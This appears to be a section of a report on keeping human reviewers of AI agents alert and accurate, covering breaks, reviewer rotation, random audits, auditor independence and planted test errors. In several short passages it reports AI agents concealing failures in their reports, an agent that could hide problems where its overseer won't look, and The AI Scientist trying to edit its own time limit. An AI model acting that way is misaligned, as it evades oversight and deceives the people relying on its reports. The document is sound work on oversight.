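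Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki got a better result from switching tasks in *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering*. Their 45 students pressed a key for every digit except 3. Halfway through, some watched a landscape film for three minutes, some did a Stroop task (a standard test of how well people ignore distracting information), and some carried on. Accuracy fell significantly only in the group that carried on. Compared with that group, the change in the odds of a correct response was about a third more favourable in the Stroop group. The estimate for the film group was nearly as large, but also compatible with no benefit. Students' minds wandered more as the session went on, with or without an interruption.

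Psychologists disagree about why breaks help. Helton and Russell think that watching uses up specific mental resources, which recover only when people stop using them. Alejandro Lleras, in a University of Illinois news release, argues that people lose focus on an unchanging goal, so they only need to drop it briefly and pick it up again. Helton and Russell dispute this in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused* (2012). The choice of task may explain some of the conflict, since watching for letters is much more like watching for ovals than a Stroop task is like responding to digits. For a reviewer, a real rest is safer than moving from one approval queue to another, because both theories predict that rest will help, while switching queues may not.

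It is unclear how long the recovery lasts. Helton and Russell's first experiment measured less than a minute of work after the break, and Chen and colleagues averaged performance over roughly 11 minutes. In *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, one-minute breaks between blocks brought performance back up. But in *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, people who took a break after half an hour were still less sensitive in the ten minutes after it than in their first ten. None of these experiments followed people through a working day. *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* treats the best way to structure breaks as an open question.

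The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so breaks that fully restored their attention would still have helped little.

### Inspectors who return to the same plant

The best evidence for replacing reviewers comes from medical device factories. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, matched seven years of FDA inspections with later product recalls. The recall rate was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant, and 57% higher after the third, than after the first.

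The investigators' verdicts also became less informative. A good result from an investigator's first visit to a plant predicted fewer recalls, but one from a repeat visit was a much less reliable guide. Yet repeat investigators were about as likely as new ones to conclude that a plant needed official action, according to the study's online appendix. Someone who tracked only the verdicts would have missed the problem, just as someone who reads only a log of approvals can miss a falling catch rate.

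The appendix covers 4,767 inspections. In 1,570 of them, the investigator had inspected the plant before, and in 73% of those, they had also done its most recent previous inspection. Each back-to-back return was associated with a recall rate about 22% higher, while a return after someone else had inspected the plant was associated with a rate about 40% lower. This suggests that rotation need not remove an experienced reviewer permanently, and that two people taking turns might do better than a series of newcomers. However, only 423 visits were returns after someone else's inspection.

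The FDA did not assign investigators at random. If it kept sending the same person to troubled plants, repeat visits would be associated with recalls even if familiarity did no harm. The researchers found that neither earlier verdicts nor recent recalls predicted repeat visits. Plants whose products needed the strictest type of approval did get more repeat visits, and the main analysis adjusted for this.

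Familiarity could weaken inspections in two ways. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017), Ball points to complacent inspectors. In Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*, Siemsen suggests that a plant may relax its standards once its managers know the investigator. Similarly, Mitchell and colleagues warn that an AI agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide problems. Rotating reviewers would make that harder, but it wouldn't remove a weakness that all the reviewers share.

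*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found a smaller effect in audits of working conditions. The study analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, comparing each factory with itself over time. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, or 6.2 instead of the average 6.5. The auditing company assigned people mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that returning auditors were getting the better factories.

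Violation counts are a weaker measure than recalls, since an auditor may report fewer problems because there are fewer to find. The researchers allowed for the general decline in violations from one audit to the next, but could not check what each auditor had missed.

They also found that audits paid for by the supplier or its agents reported 8% fewer violations than those paid for by the buyer, a gap twice as large as the 4%. For AI agents, whether reviewers answer to the team that wants the work finished may therefore matter more than how long they have been reviewing it.

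### The dispute over audit partners

Financial auditing has tried compulsory rotation for decades. The audit partner is the accountant who leads the audit of a company's accounts, and since the early 2000s US rules have made partners hand over a listed client after five years. Researchers still disagree about whether this helps:

- Better audits. Lennox, Wu and Zhang, in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, used Chinese data on the corrections that auditors made to companies' accounts. They found higher-quality audits in the years immediately surrounding a rotation.
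- Worse audits. Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*, found lower-quality financial reports in a new partner's first two years than in the old partner's last two, especially at larger clients.
- Little change. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, studied 3,333 US clients and 3,852 changes of partner between 2008 and 2014. Quality did not decline as partners stayed, and they found little benefit from a fresh look. Robert Whited, who co-authored another US study, told CPA Practice Advisor (2020) that it found no improvement in the first year or two either.

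The Chinese result could reflect deterrence as well as new partners noticing what their predecessors missed. A partner who knows that a successor will soon review the files has a reason to be careful. China and the US also differ in how closely regulators and investors watch auditors, so rotation could work in one country and add little in the other.

Gipper and colleagues use the largest of the US datasets described here, and they compare each client with itself. But their result doesn't show that rotation is useless. The five-year limit applied to every partner in the study, so they couldn't measure what happens after ten years with the same client. They suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a decline. Companies also announced more corrections to past accounts in the two years after a change of partner, which may mean that new partners noticed errors their predecessors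 had missed.

To keep quality steady, audit firms also spent more total hours on the audit after a handover, while fees dropped at first. Hours then fell over the new partner's term. At large clients, total partner hours rose in the outgoing partner's last year, which fits reports that successors "shadow" them before taking over. An organisation that rotates its reviewers without allowing this extra time should expect a worse result. The published version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, adds that the transition seemed more disruptive when several members of the audit team were new to the client at once.

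Bringing a former partner back also has risks. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* reports that partners who returned to a client after the compulsory gap tended to treat it more favourably. Returns were also more likely when the replacement had just imposed larger corrections on the client, so some clients may have been looking for a more lenient auditor. The FDA's returning investigators did not show this pattern, perhaps because a plant doesn't hire its inspector. A team should have no say in which former reviewers return to review its work.

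### Fresh eyes, less knowledge

Short and colleagues also found that teams with more experienced or better-trained auditors reported more violations. They estimated that a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the auditing company would report about a fifth more than a team whose longest-serving member had one, which is far larger than the 4% difference associated with a returning auditor. Replacing a veteran with another veteran could therefore be worthwhile even where replacing them with a novice is not.

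Newcomers may also adopt the old standard. A new official on NASA's flight reviews would have learned that foam strikes were "in-family", because the paperwork said so. Suppose that a reviewer's catch rate is the share of dangerous actions they recognise, multiplied by the share of those they still object to. These figures are invented:

| Reviewer | Recognises | Objects to | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
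| Established reviewer who has grown used to some dangers | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| Newcomer with an independent standard | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Newcomer who adopts the team's standard | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Independent newcomer after three months | 65% | 95% | 62% |

In this example, rotation makes review worse at first, and helps overall only if the newcomer learns the system faster than they pick up the team's habits. If terms were very short, review would get worse with each rotation and the reviewer would leave before it improved.

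### A schedule for reviewing coding agents

Six engineers might review coding agents in pairs, with one pair for each of three systems: payments, customer accounts and internal tools. The intervals below are starting points, since no study has established the best ones for this work.

| What changes | How often | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers stop and rest, without opening another queue | Five minutes after every 20 minutes of review | Detection falls early in a watch |
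| The longer-serving reviewer on each system moves to the next one | Every three months | Someone on each system always has at least three months' experience |
| Standing permissions expire unless the newcomer renews them | At each move | Coverage otherwise shrinks unnoticed |
| Reviewers do an ordinary task on their system without an agent | One day a fortnight | Practice at the underlying work |

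Each engineer spends six months on a system and returns to it after a year away. Three engineers change systems each quarter. If each spends a week shadowing before taking over, the shadowing takes three of the team's 78 working weeks in the quarter, or about 4%, plus the time of the people they shadow.

In a handover, the new reviewer should first get the facts needed to recognise harm: how the system works, which data and commands could do lasting damage, what the agent is allowed to do, and which incidents have already happened. The new reviewer then reviews a sample of recent actions alone and writes down anything that looks wrong. The departing reviewer hands over the list of accepted exceptions only after that, with the original limit, the date and the evidence for each. If the new reviewer objected to something on the list, the team has to justify the exception again, and having always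 allowed it does not count as evidence.

The team could test whether rotation helps by tossing a coin for each system every quarter to decide whether the longer-serving reviewer moves or stays, then comparing catch rates and false-alarm rates after moves and after stays. A rise in rejections alone would be weak evidence, because a nervous newcomer may reject more of everything. The comparison should cover the whole quarter, because early results would mostly reflect the newcomer's inexperience.

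Dangerous actions are too rare for this comparison. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between catch rates of 40% and 60% requires about 100 dangerous prompts in each group. If 3 prompts in 1,000 are dangerous, each group would have to review more than 30,000 prompts. The team would have to plant known errors in the queue instead. At one planted error per reviewer per week, the comparison would take about eight months, and probably longer, because results from the same six people are not independent.

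Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break, rotated or retrained. The trial should exclude rotations triggered this way from its comparison, because they would put a disproportionate share of the weakest reviewers in the rotated group.

### Does working without AI preserve skill?

The fortnightly day without an agent has the least evidence. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of a task, but they cite no trial showing that either keeps reviewers of agents competent.

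The colonoscopy studies give some reason to doubt that rotation would help. The Polish doctors whose unassisted detection fell were still doing many examinations without AI. If AI caused the drop, those examinations did not prevent it. But they were routine examinations, and practice exercises with feedback might work better.

A randomised trial like the one doctors need would take several teams, because six engineers are too few. Half the engineers would do the fortnightly day for six months, and everyone would then look, without AI help, for faults in the same recorded agent runs. The runs should include faults that pass the automatic tests, since those are the faults a team most needs a reviewer who understands the code to catch.

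## What can random deep audits detect and deter?

A deep audit re-examines a sample of past decisions, with more time and better evidence than the first reviewer had. Unlike reviewer rotation, it doesn't change who makes the first decision. Audits can deter careless review, because reviewers expect someone to check their work, and they can measure how much harm gets through.

Detecting carelessness and deterring it conflict a little. To deter carelessness, an organisation should tell everyone about its audits. But if reviewers know which week's decisions the auditors will examine, they will take more care that week, and ordinary review will look better than it is. The organisation can partly solve this by announcing the audit rate but choosing the sample after the reviews are done.

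### Audits that deterred theft

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a road with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. In randomly chosen subdistricts, villages learned before construction began that auditors would definitely check theirs and read out the findings at an open village meeting.

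Olken measured theft separately from the audits. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to see how much rock, sand and gravel they contained, and surveyors asked about local prices and wages. Olken used this data to estimate what each road had cost, then compared the estimate with what the village claimed to have spent. He found 27.7% of the money missing in villages with the usual audit risk and 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. The drop ranges from 4.8 to 9.1 percentage points depending on the analysis, and Olken settles on about eight.

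Most of the effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit. Auditors visited some villages during construction, when they could still demand corrections, and others only after the engineers had taken their measurements. The effect did not differ significantly between the two groups of villages.

The auditors were much worse at proving theft. They reported problems in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or a missing receipt. Olken suggests this may be why almost a fifth of the money still went missing where an audit was certain. Officials who expected an audit also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not examine.

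Brazilian municipalities were much less likely to be audited. Since 2003 the federal government has picked municipalities by public lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two to examine how it spent federal money. The chance of selection averaged 1.3% per lottery and between 9% and 26% over a mayor's term, depending on the state. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities on their first audit with others that had been audited before. Those with a previous audit had about 8% less corruption.

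News of an audit also had an effect. In places with local AM radio, each audited neighbouring municipality was associated with 7.5% less corruption. Avis and colleagues estimate that fear of legal consequences explains 72% of the overall reduction. That fear was reasonable, since an audit made later legal action about 20% more likely.

Avis and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig that is closer to what an employer might do. The Brazilian government told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, in a year's time. The announcement raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points, and the share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about a fifth.

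However, deterrence may also decay. Avis and colleagues cite a study of Puerto Rico in which audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption at first, but the effect had disappeared by later rounds of audits.

### Can an audit deter inattention?

Some careless review is a choice, just as stealing is. Reviewers decide whether to open a script before approving it and whether to grant a broad standing permission, and an audit could plausibly influence both decisions. But reviewers don't choose to let their minds wander at the fortieth prompt, and those who haven't noticed that they have stopped reading can't respond to the threat of an audit.

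The Brazilian auditors recorded mismanagement, such as badly completed documents or poorly stored food, separately from corruption. Avis and colleagues found no detectable effect of an earlier audit on mismanagement. They estimated a fall of about 2%, but the data are compatible with anything from a 10% fall to a 6% rise, so an earlier audit could have reduced mismanagement as much as it reduced corruption. Mismanagement is also only loosely similar to inattention, since a town may store food badly because it has nowhere better to put it.

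The hand-washing studies are a closer comparison. Caregivers cleaned their hands more once hospitals monitored them individually, but even those wearing badges complied less as a shift went on. Monitoring seems to raise initial compliance without preventing it from falling as people tire. Better initial performance would still help a great deal in reviewing AI agents, since Anthropic's testers did badly from the start.

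How much an audit deters also depends on what the auditors examine. Suppose a reviewer approves 1,000 prompts without reading them, 3 of which are dangerous, and auditors re-examine 2% of the approvals. If they look only for dangerous actions, there is a 94% chance that they will find nothing wrong. If they also check how the reviewer worked, for example whether the reviewer opened the script, they will find about 20 approvals that the reviewer gave without reading the prompt. The risk is that reviewers learn to open scripts without reading them, which would pass this check.

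Penalties can also distort review. If auditors examine only approvals, reviewers can be penalised for a miss but never for a false alarm, so their safest response is to refuse more of everything. Auditing some refusals as well would reduce that incentive. Passi and Singh warn that people who oversee agents risk becoming "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. A penalty is particularly hard to justify if the prompt did not give the reviewer enough information to judge the action.

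An organisation could test deterrence by telling a randomly chosen half of its reviewers that auditors will re-examine 2% of their decisions, and telling the other half 20%. If the second group catches more errors early in a session but its detection rate falls just as fast, the threat of audit has changed what reviewers choose to do but has not reduced their fatigue.

### Who pays the auditor, and who checks the auditor's work?

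An audit is of little use if the auditor has a reason to find nothing. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must submit a yearly environmental audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 of these factories over two years. Under the existing system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The usual fee was too low to cover all the measurements, which suggests that auditors often skipped some.

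The researchers sent independent technicians to take the same readings again. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported pollution within the legal limit when it was above the limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would look plausible and attract little attention.

The system already had rules that should have prevented this. Auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Compulsory rotation therefore did not keep auditors honest while the plants chose and paid them.

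The researchers and the state regulator moved about half the plants, 233 according to 3ie, one of the study's funders, to a system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Technicians repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
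- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the pollution limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut theirs most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

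Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They have some weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. An organisation that copied only the cheapest part, such as random assignment, could not count on the same result.

For AI agents, this suggests that the team that wants an agent's work finished should not choose the auditors or control their budget. Somebody should also repeat some of the audits without telling the auditors which ones.

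### How many approvals should auditors check?

Suppose that auditors pick each approval with probability *q*, and that *k* of the approvals are bad. Each bad approval escapes the sample with probability 1 − *q*, so all of them escape with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*. The chance that auditors examine at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

| Bad approvals | Chance of examining at least one, 2% audited | Chance of examining at least one, 10% audited |
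|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 3 | 6% | 27% |
| 50 | 64% | 99% |
| 150 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

A small random audit is therefore likely to reveal widespread carelessness but unlikely to find a few isolated mistakes. The table's figures also apply only if auditors recognise every bad approval they examine. If they recognise only half, the chance that a 2% audit detects at least one of 50 bad approvals drops from 64% to about 40%.

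A sample in which auditors find nothing wrong also puts an upper limit on the likely rate of bad approvals. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, if a sample of 300 is clean, auditors can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all approvals are bad. That may be reassuring if a bad approval only leaves a file untidy, but not if it can delete a customer database, because 1% would be 1,000 bad approvals in every 100,000.

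If only 1 command in 10,000 is dangerous, 97% of random samples of 300 commands will contain none (0.9999^300 = 0.97). An audit of that size would almost always find no missed dangerous commands, whether reviewers were catching all of them or none. Auditors would need to check about 200,000 commands to find 20 dangerous ones. At 15 minutes each, that would take one person about 25 years.

### Looking harder where the risk is

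Auditors can do much better if they sample risky actions more heavily. In an invented example, an agent's reviewers approve 100,000 actions in a quarter, 10 of them dangerous, and the auditors have time for 1,000 deep audits. A simple rule labels an action high-risk if it deletes data, sends information outside the company, uses a password or installs software.

| | Approved actions | Dangerous | Audits, simple random sample | Audits, weighted sample |
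|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 2,000 | 8 | About 20 | 800 |
| Ordinary | 98,000 | 2 | About 980 | 200 |
| Chance of examining at least one dangerous action | | | 10% | 98% |

The auditors then have to correct for the weighting, or they will greatly overestimate the number of dangerous actions. Suppose they find 3 dangerous actions, all labelled high-risk. They should count each finding as 1 divided by its chance of selection. High-risk actions had a 40% chance, so each finding counts as 2.5, and the estimate is 7.5 dangerous actions among the 100,000. Without the correction, they would scale up 3 in 1,000 and estimate 300.

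The corrected estimate is much less reliable for ordinary actions. Each had only about a 0.2% chance of selection, so a single dangerous one in the sample would count as 490 and dominate the estimate. If the auditors find none in their 200 ordinary actions, the true rate among all ordinary actions could still be as high as 1.5%, or nearly 1,500 actions. Every action needs some chance of selection, because otherwise the audit provides no information about the actions the rule classifies as safe.

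If the software that screens an agent's actions also chooses which ones to audit, auditors will rarely see the kinds of danger that the software fails to recognise.

An audit of approvals finds only the reviewers' misses. To estimate the catch rate, auditors also need to know how many refused actions were really dangerous. Suppose they re-examine all the refusals and confirm that 5 were. Finding 3 misses at a 40% sampling rate suggests about 7.5 misses among the high-risk actions, which gives a catch rate of 5 / 12.5, or 40%. But the same 3 findings are compatible with 3 to about 18 misses, so the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. An audit this imprecise could easily fail to reveal a serious decline from one quarter to the next. Planted errors avoid the problem, because the organisation knows how many there are.

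### What makes an audit deep

An auditor who sees only the prompt that the first reviewer saw will often repeat that reviewer's mistake, just as NASA's upper-level reviewers repeated the project engineers' mistake. The auditor needs the raw record of what the AI agent did: the commands, the files before and after, and the replies from other systems.

The agent's own summary is a poor substitute for a deep audit, since agents sometimes conceal failures in their reports. An agent can also break a rule and still produce a normal-looking result. Passi and Singh describe how the company Sakana AI tested The AI Scientist, a system that ran experiments under a time limit. When an experiment took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiment faster. Someone who read only the results might never have known about the attempt.

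Developers often rely on similar shortcuts. In studies cited by Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. A deep audit should compare the plan with the commands that actually ran, and check the code for faults that the tests do not cover. Mitchell and colleagues note that the details of an agent's run are spread across components that can change or disappear, so this is possible only if the organisation saves those details at the time, preferably where the agent cannot alter them.

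The auditor should also judge the action before seeing the first reviewer's verdict. Mitchell and colleagues point to anchoring bias, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. A colleague's approval could well have the same effect. Even if the verdict is hidden, auditors can infer it if they know that every item in their queue was approved. Mixing in refused actions prevents this. It also makes dangerous items more common in the queue, which should help auditors notice them.

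Auditors miss problems too, and having two of them check the same items separately shows roughly how many. Suppose the first finds 12 problems, the second finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The first auditor found 8 of the second's 10, or 80%. If that is the first auditor's usual rate, there are about 15 problems in total, of which the two auditors together found 14. The real total is probably higher, because both auditors are likely to miss subtle problems.

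### The White House accord

Outside audits of AI companies may soon become more common in the United States. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord concerns each company's controls on its most advanced models, a much broader subject than one reviewer's approvals. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

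1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them.

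The accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a first board committee meeting on compliance.

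The commitments are voluntary, and Stan reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that misses a deadline has broken no rule. The text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

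Each company is to hire its own auditor, the arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat. None of the four layers re-checks the outside auditor's findings. The board committee is a partial safeguard, if its members are independent and control the auditor's contract. AI companies also have reputations to protect, and a failed audit might hurt them more than it would hurt a dye factory. But it is unclear whether the auditors will see raw logs or only what the company prepares, whether they will choose their own samples, and whether anyone outside the company will read the results.

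Outsiders could look for the warning signs seen in Gujarat's audit system, where auditors charged less than an honest audit would have cost and a suspicious number of plants passed by a narrow margin. If the companies publish how many hours their auditors worked, what records they examined and how many failures they found, outsiders will find it much easier to judge whether the audits are real.

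## Do planted errors keep reviewers alert?

Planted errors are harmless test items that an organisation inserts into the review stream to count how many its reviewers catch. In the adversarial form, a red team (people hired to act as attackers) designs the items to get past reviewers.

Planted errors measure the catch rate. They might also make reviewers more attentive, because problems no longer seem so rare, and might teach them through feedback on what they missed. The evidence is much better for measurement than for teaching.

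### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Many countries require airports to test baggage screeners through threat image projection, in which software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If screeners flag it, they see a message that the threat was fictional. Under EU rules, screeners who detect too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

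In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied a European airport where screeners detected 88% of the fictional threats. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images, they judged about a third of the airport's fictional threats to be unrealistic in some way. Some threats seemed to pass through another object. Others were placed where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images showing loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those showing a bag.

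An airport's detection rate overstates screeners' performance if they recognise the fakes. The effect can't be very large here, because even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the realistic ones to reach 88% overall. Riz à Porta and colleagues raise the more serious concern that screeners may start looking for signs of fakery instead of weapons.

Covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a banned item through a checkpoint, have given far worse results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of up to 95% for baggage screeners. The figure comes from a 2015 ABC News report that undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security got banned items through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Even allowing for the small sample, the true catch rate was probably no higher than about 12%.

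The two figures are not directly comparable, because the covert tests took place in a different country and covered searches of people as well as X-rays. The covert testers could also choose an item and a hiding place that they expected to work, whereas the European airport drew on a library of images. The images that the researchers analysed had appeared an average of about 376 times each in a year. A high catch rate on a familiar library is weak evidence of how well reviewers would catch someone trying to get past them.

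### Making danger seem less rare

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one raised detection. That method inserted bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into long stretches with rare targets and no feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms. Caruso and colleagues report that the shift lasted after targets became rare again.

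Planted targets scattered one at a time also work, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In all four experiments, people found more of the real targets when the researchers added planted ones. Detection rose from 68.7% to 74.4% in the last experiment. The gain did not depend significantly on whether people got feedback on the planted targets, so encountering more targets probably accounts for most of it.

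But the benefit was narrow. In one experiment, people searched for two letters. When every planted target was the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. In a later experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often. A reviewer of AI agents who keeps seeing planted deletions may similarly get better at noticing deletions but not data leaks.

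Planted targets were also very frequent. In the first experiment, they made up one image in six, which raised the share of images containing a target from 10% to 25%. The table below applies signal detection theory to a much rarer danger. It assumes 1,000 real permission prompts, 3 of them dangerous, and a reviewer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 who treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. It also assumes that the reviewer can't recognise planted errors and adjusts fully to how often dangerous prompts appear.

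| Planted errors added | Real dangerous prompts caught, out of 3 | Harmless prompts wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 50 | 2.3 | 94 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 259 |

Planting two errors per 1,000 prompts would help to measure the catch rate but would barely change it. Planting 50 would more than triple the catch rate, but the reviewer would also refuse about 90 more harmless actions. That could still be worthwhile if the organisation considers a miss far worse than ten false alarms, because the reviewer would then have been too reluctant to refuse before the errors were planted.

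Real reviewers may behave differently from the model. False alarms did not rise in the letter-search experiments, but they were rare to begin with because a T is easy to tell from an L. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, so an organisation that can afford a second reader may have no reason to use planted errors for this purpose.

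Researchers have also raised detection without planting errors. In experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, people caught more rare targets after researchers falsely told them that they had missed some. But in a mammography task, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer. An employer who tried this would also give reviewers a good reason to distrust every later test result.

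### Do phishing tests teach anything?

Many companies send their staff simulated phishing emails, which imitate messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link or revealing a password. Anyone who clicks the link sees a training page. Each email is a planted error, and the employee is the reviewer.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a trial with more than 19,500 employees of a large US hospital system. Over eight months, the organisation sent out ten different fake emails. It randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group, whose members saw only an error message when they clicked.

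On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. In the control group, fewer than 2% of people fell for a request to reset an Outlook password, but 31% fell for a notice about holiday policy. A company that sent the holiday notice in spring and the password request in autumn would therefore see a large drop in clicks even if its staff had learned nothing.

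The training had little chance to work, because more than half of visits to a training page ended within ten seconds and people completed the training in only 24% of visits. People who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who saw one but didn't finish it, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

An earlier trial at another company found that training made things worse. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), half the participants went to a training page after falling for a fake email and half did not. The trained half clicked 3,593 times and the untrained half 3,087 times. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, 2024) found that this kind of training does have some benefit, which comes from the periodic reminder that phishing exists. Employees rarely read the training material, partly because they lack the time.

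Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, offer a possible reason why training can backfire. They followed 19,341 university employees through 17 campaigns of fake emails. People who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people, but clicking and then seeing the training page also seemed to raise the chance of clicking next time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

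Hydari and colleagues suggest that people become bolder when a click has no consequences. Staff who engaged with the training page were more likely to click again than those who dismissed it. The effect largely disappeared when the page used an emotional appeal or explained clearly how to report a suspicious message. The training was not assigned at random, so the estimates depend on how well the statistical model separated the training's effect from the habits of people who click.

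A reviewer of AI agents who approves a planted deletion and sees no damage may likewise conclude, wrongly, that approving deletions is safe.

### Why the results differ between tasks

Looking for threats is a baggage screener's main job, and screeners see planted ones routinely. Office workers are trying to get through their email, and those in the hospital trial received about one fake phishing email a month. Only those who clicked saw any training. They were typically about 10% of recipients, although more than half of all employees fell for at least one fake by the end. The letter-search experiments also tested people in the same session as the planted targets, whereas the phishing trials tested them weeks later.

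A permission prompt is more like an email than a suitcase, because it interrupts someone who is trying to do something else. Reviewers are therefore likely to learn little from planted errors if the lesson is a page of general advice. Making the advice compulsory probably won't fix this. The hospital's employees also had to complete annual security training, and those who had completed it recently were no better at avoiding the fake emails.

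Short feedback on the reviewer's own mistake is more promising, since it seemed to help the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

### How many planted errors does a team need?

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers was itself a planted-error test, and the catch rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% later on. Suppose a team wants to detect a fall of that size from one period to the next. The number of planted errors it needs in each period is approximately

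n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the catch rates before and after the fall. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a change when there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With 17% and 5%, this comes to 7.84 × (0.141 + 0.048) / 0.0144, or about 103.

| Fall in catch rate | Planted errors needed in each period | Weeks per period, 6 reviewers | Weeks per period, 50 reviewers |
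|---|---|---|---|
| 17% to 5% | 103 | 17 | 2 |
| 60% to 20% | 20 | 3 | Under 1 |
| 60% to 40% | 95 | 16 | 2 |
| 60% to 50% | 385 | 64 | 8 |

The last two columns assume that each reviewer gets one planted error a week. A team of six would need four months to establish its normal catch rate and another four to confirm that the rate had fallen from 17% to 5%. Small teams therefore have to pool their results with other teams or accept late warnings. Planting errors more often would shorten these times, but reviewers would soon expect the tests.

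A cruder rule can give an earlier warning if the team normally catches most planted errors. Suppose six reviewers with a 60% catch rate agree to investigate whenever the team misses five planted errors in a row. This would happen by chance about once every 160 errors, or roughly twice a year, so it wouldn't prove that anything had changed. If the catch rate fell to 20%, the team would reach five straight misses after about 10 errors on average, or less than two weeks.

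Reports of catch rates should always include the count and a range. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, but the 95% range runs from about 39% to 78%. If they catch 9 of 20 the next quarter, the rate appears to drop by 15 points, but the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 40 points to a rise of about 15. A chart showing only 60% and 45% would therefore cause unjustified alarm. But a manager would also be wrong to conclude from the wide range that nothing was wrong, because 40 planted errors across two quarters are too few to rule out a serious decline.

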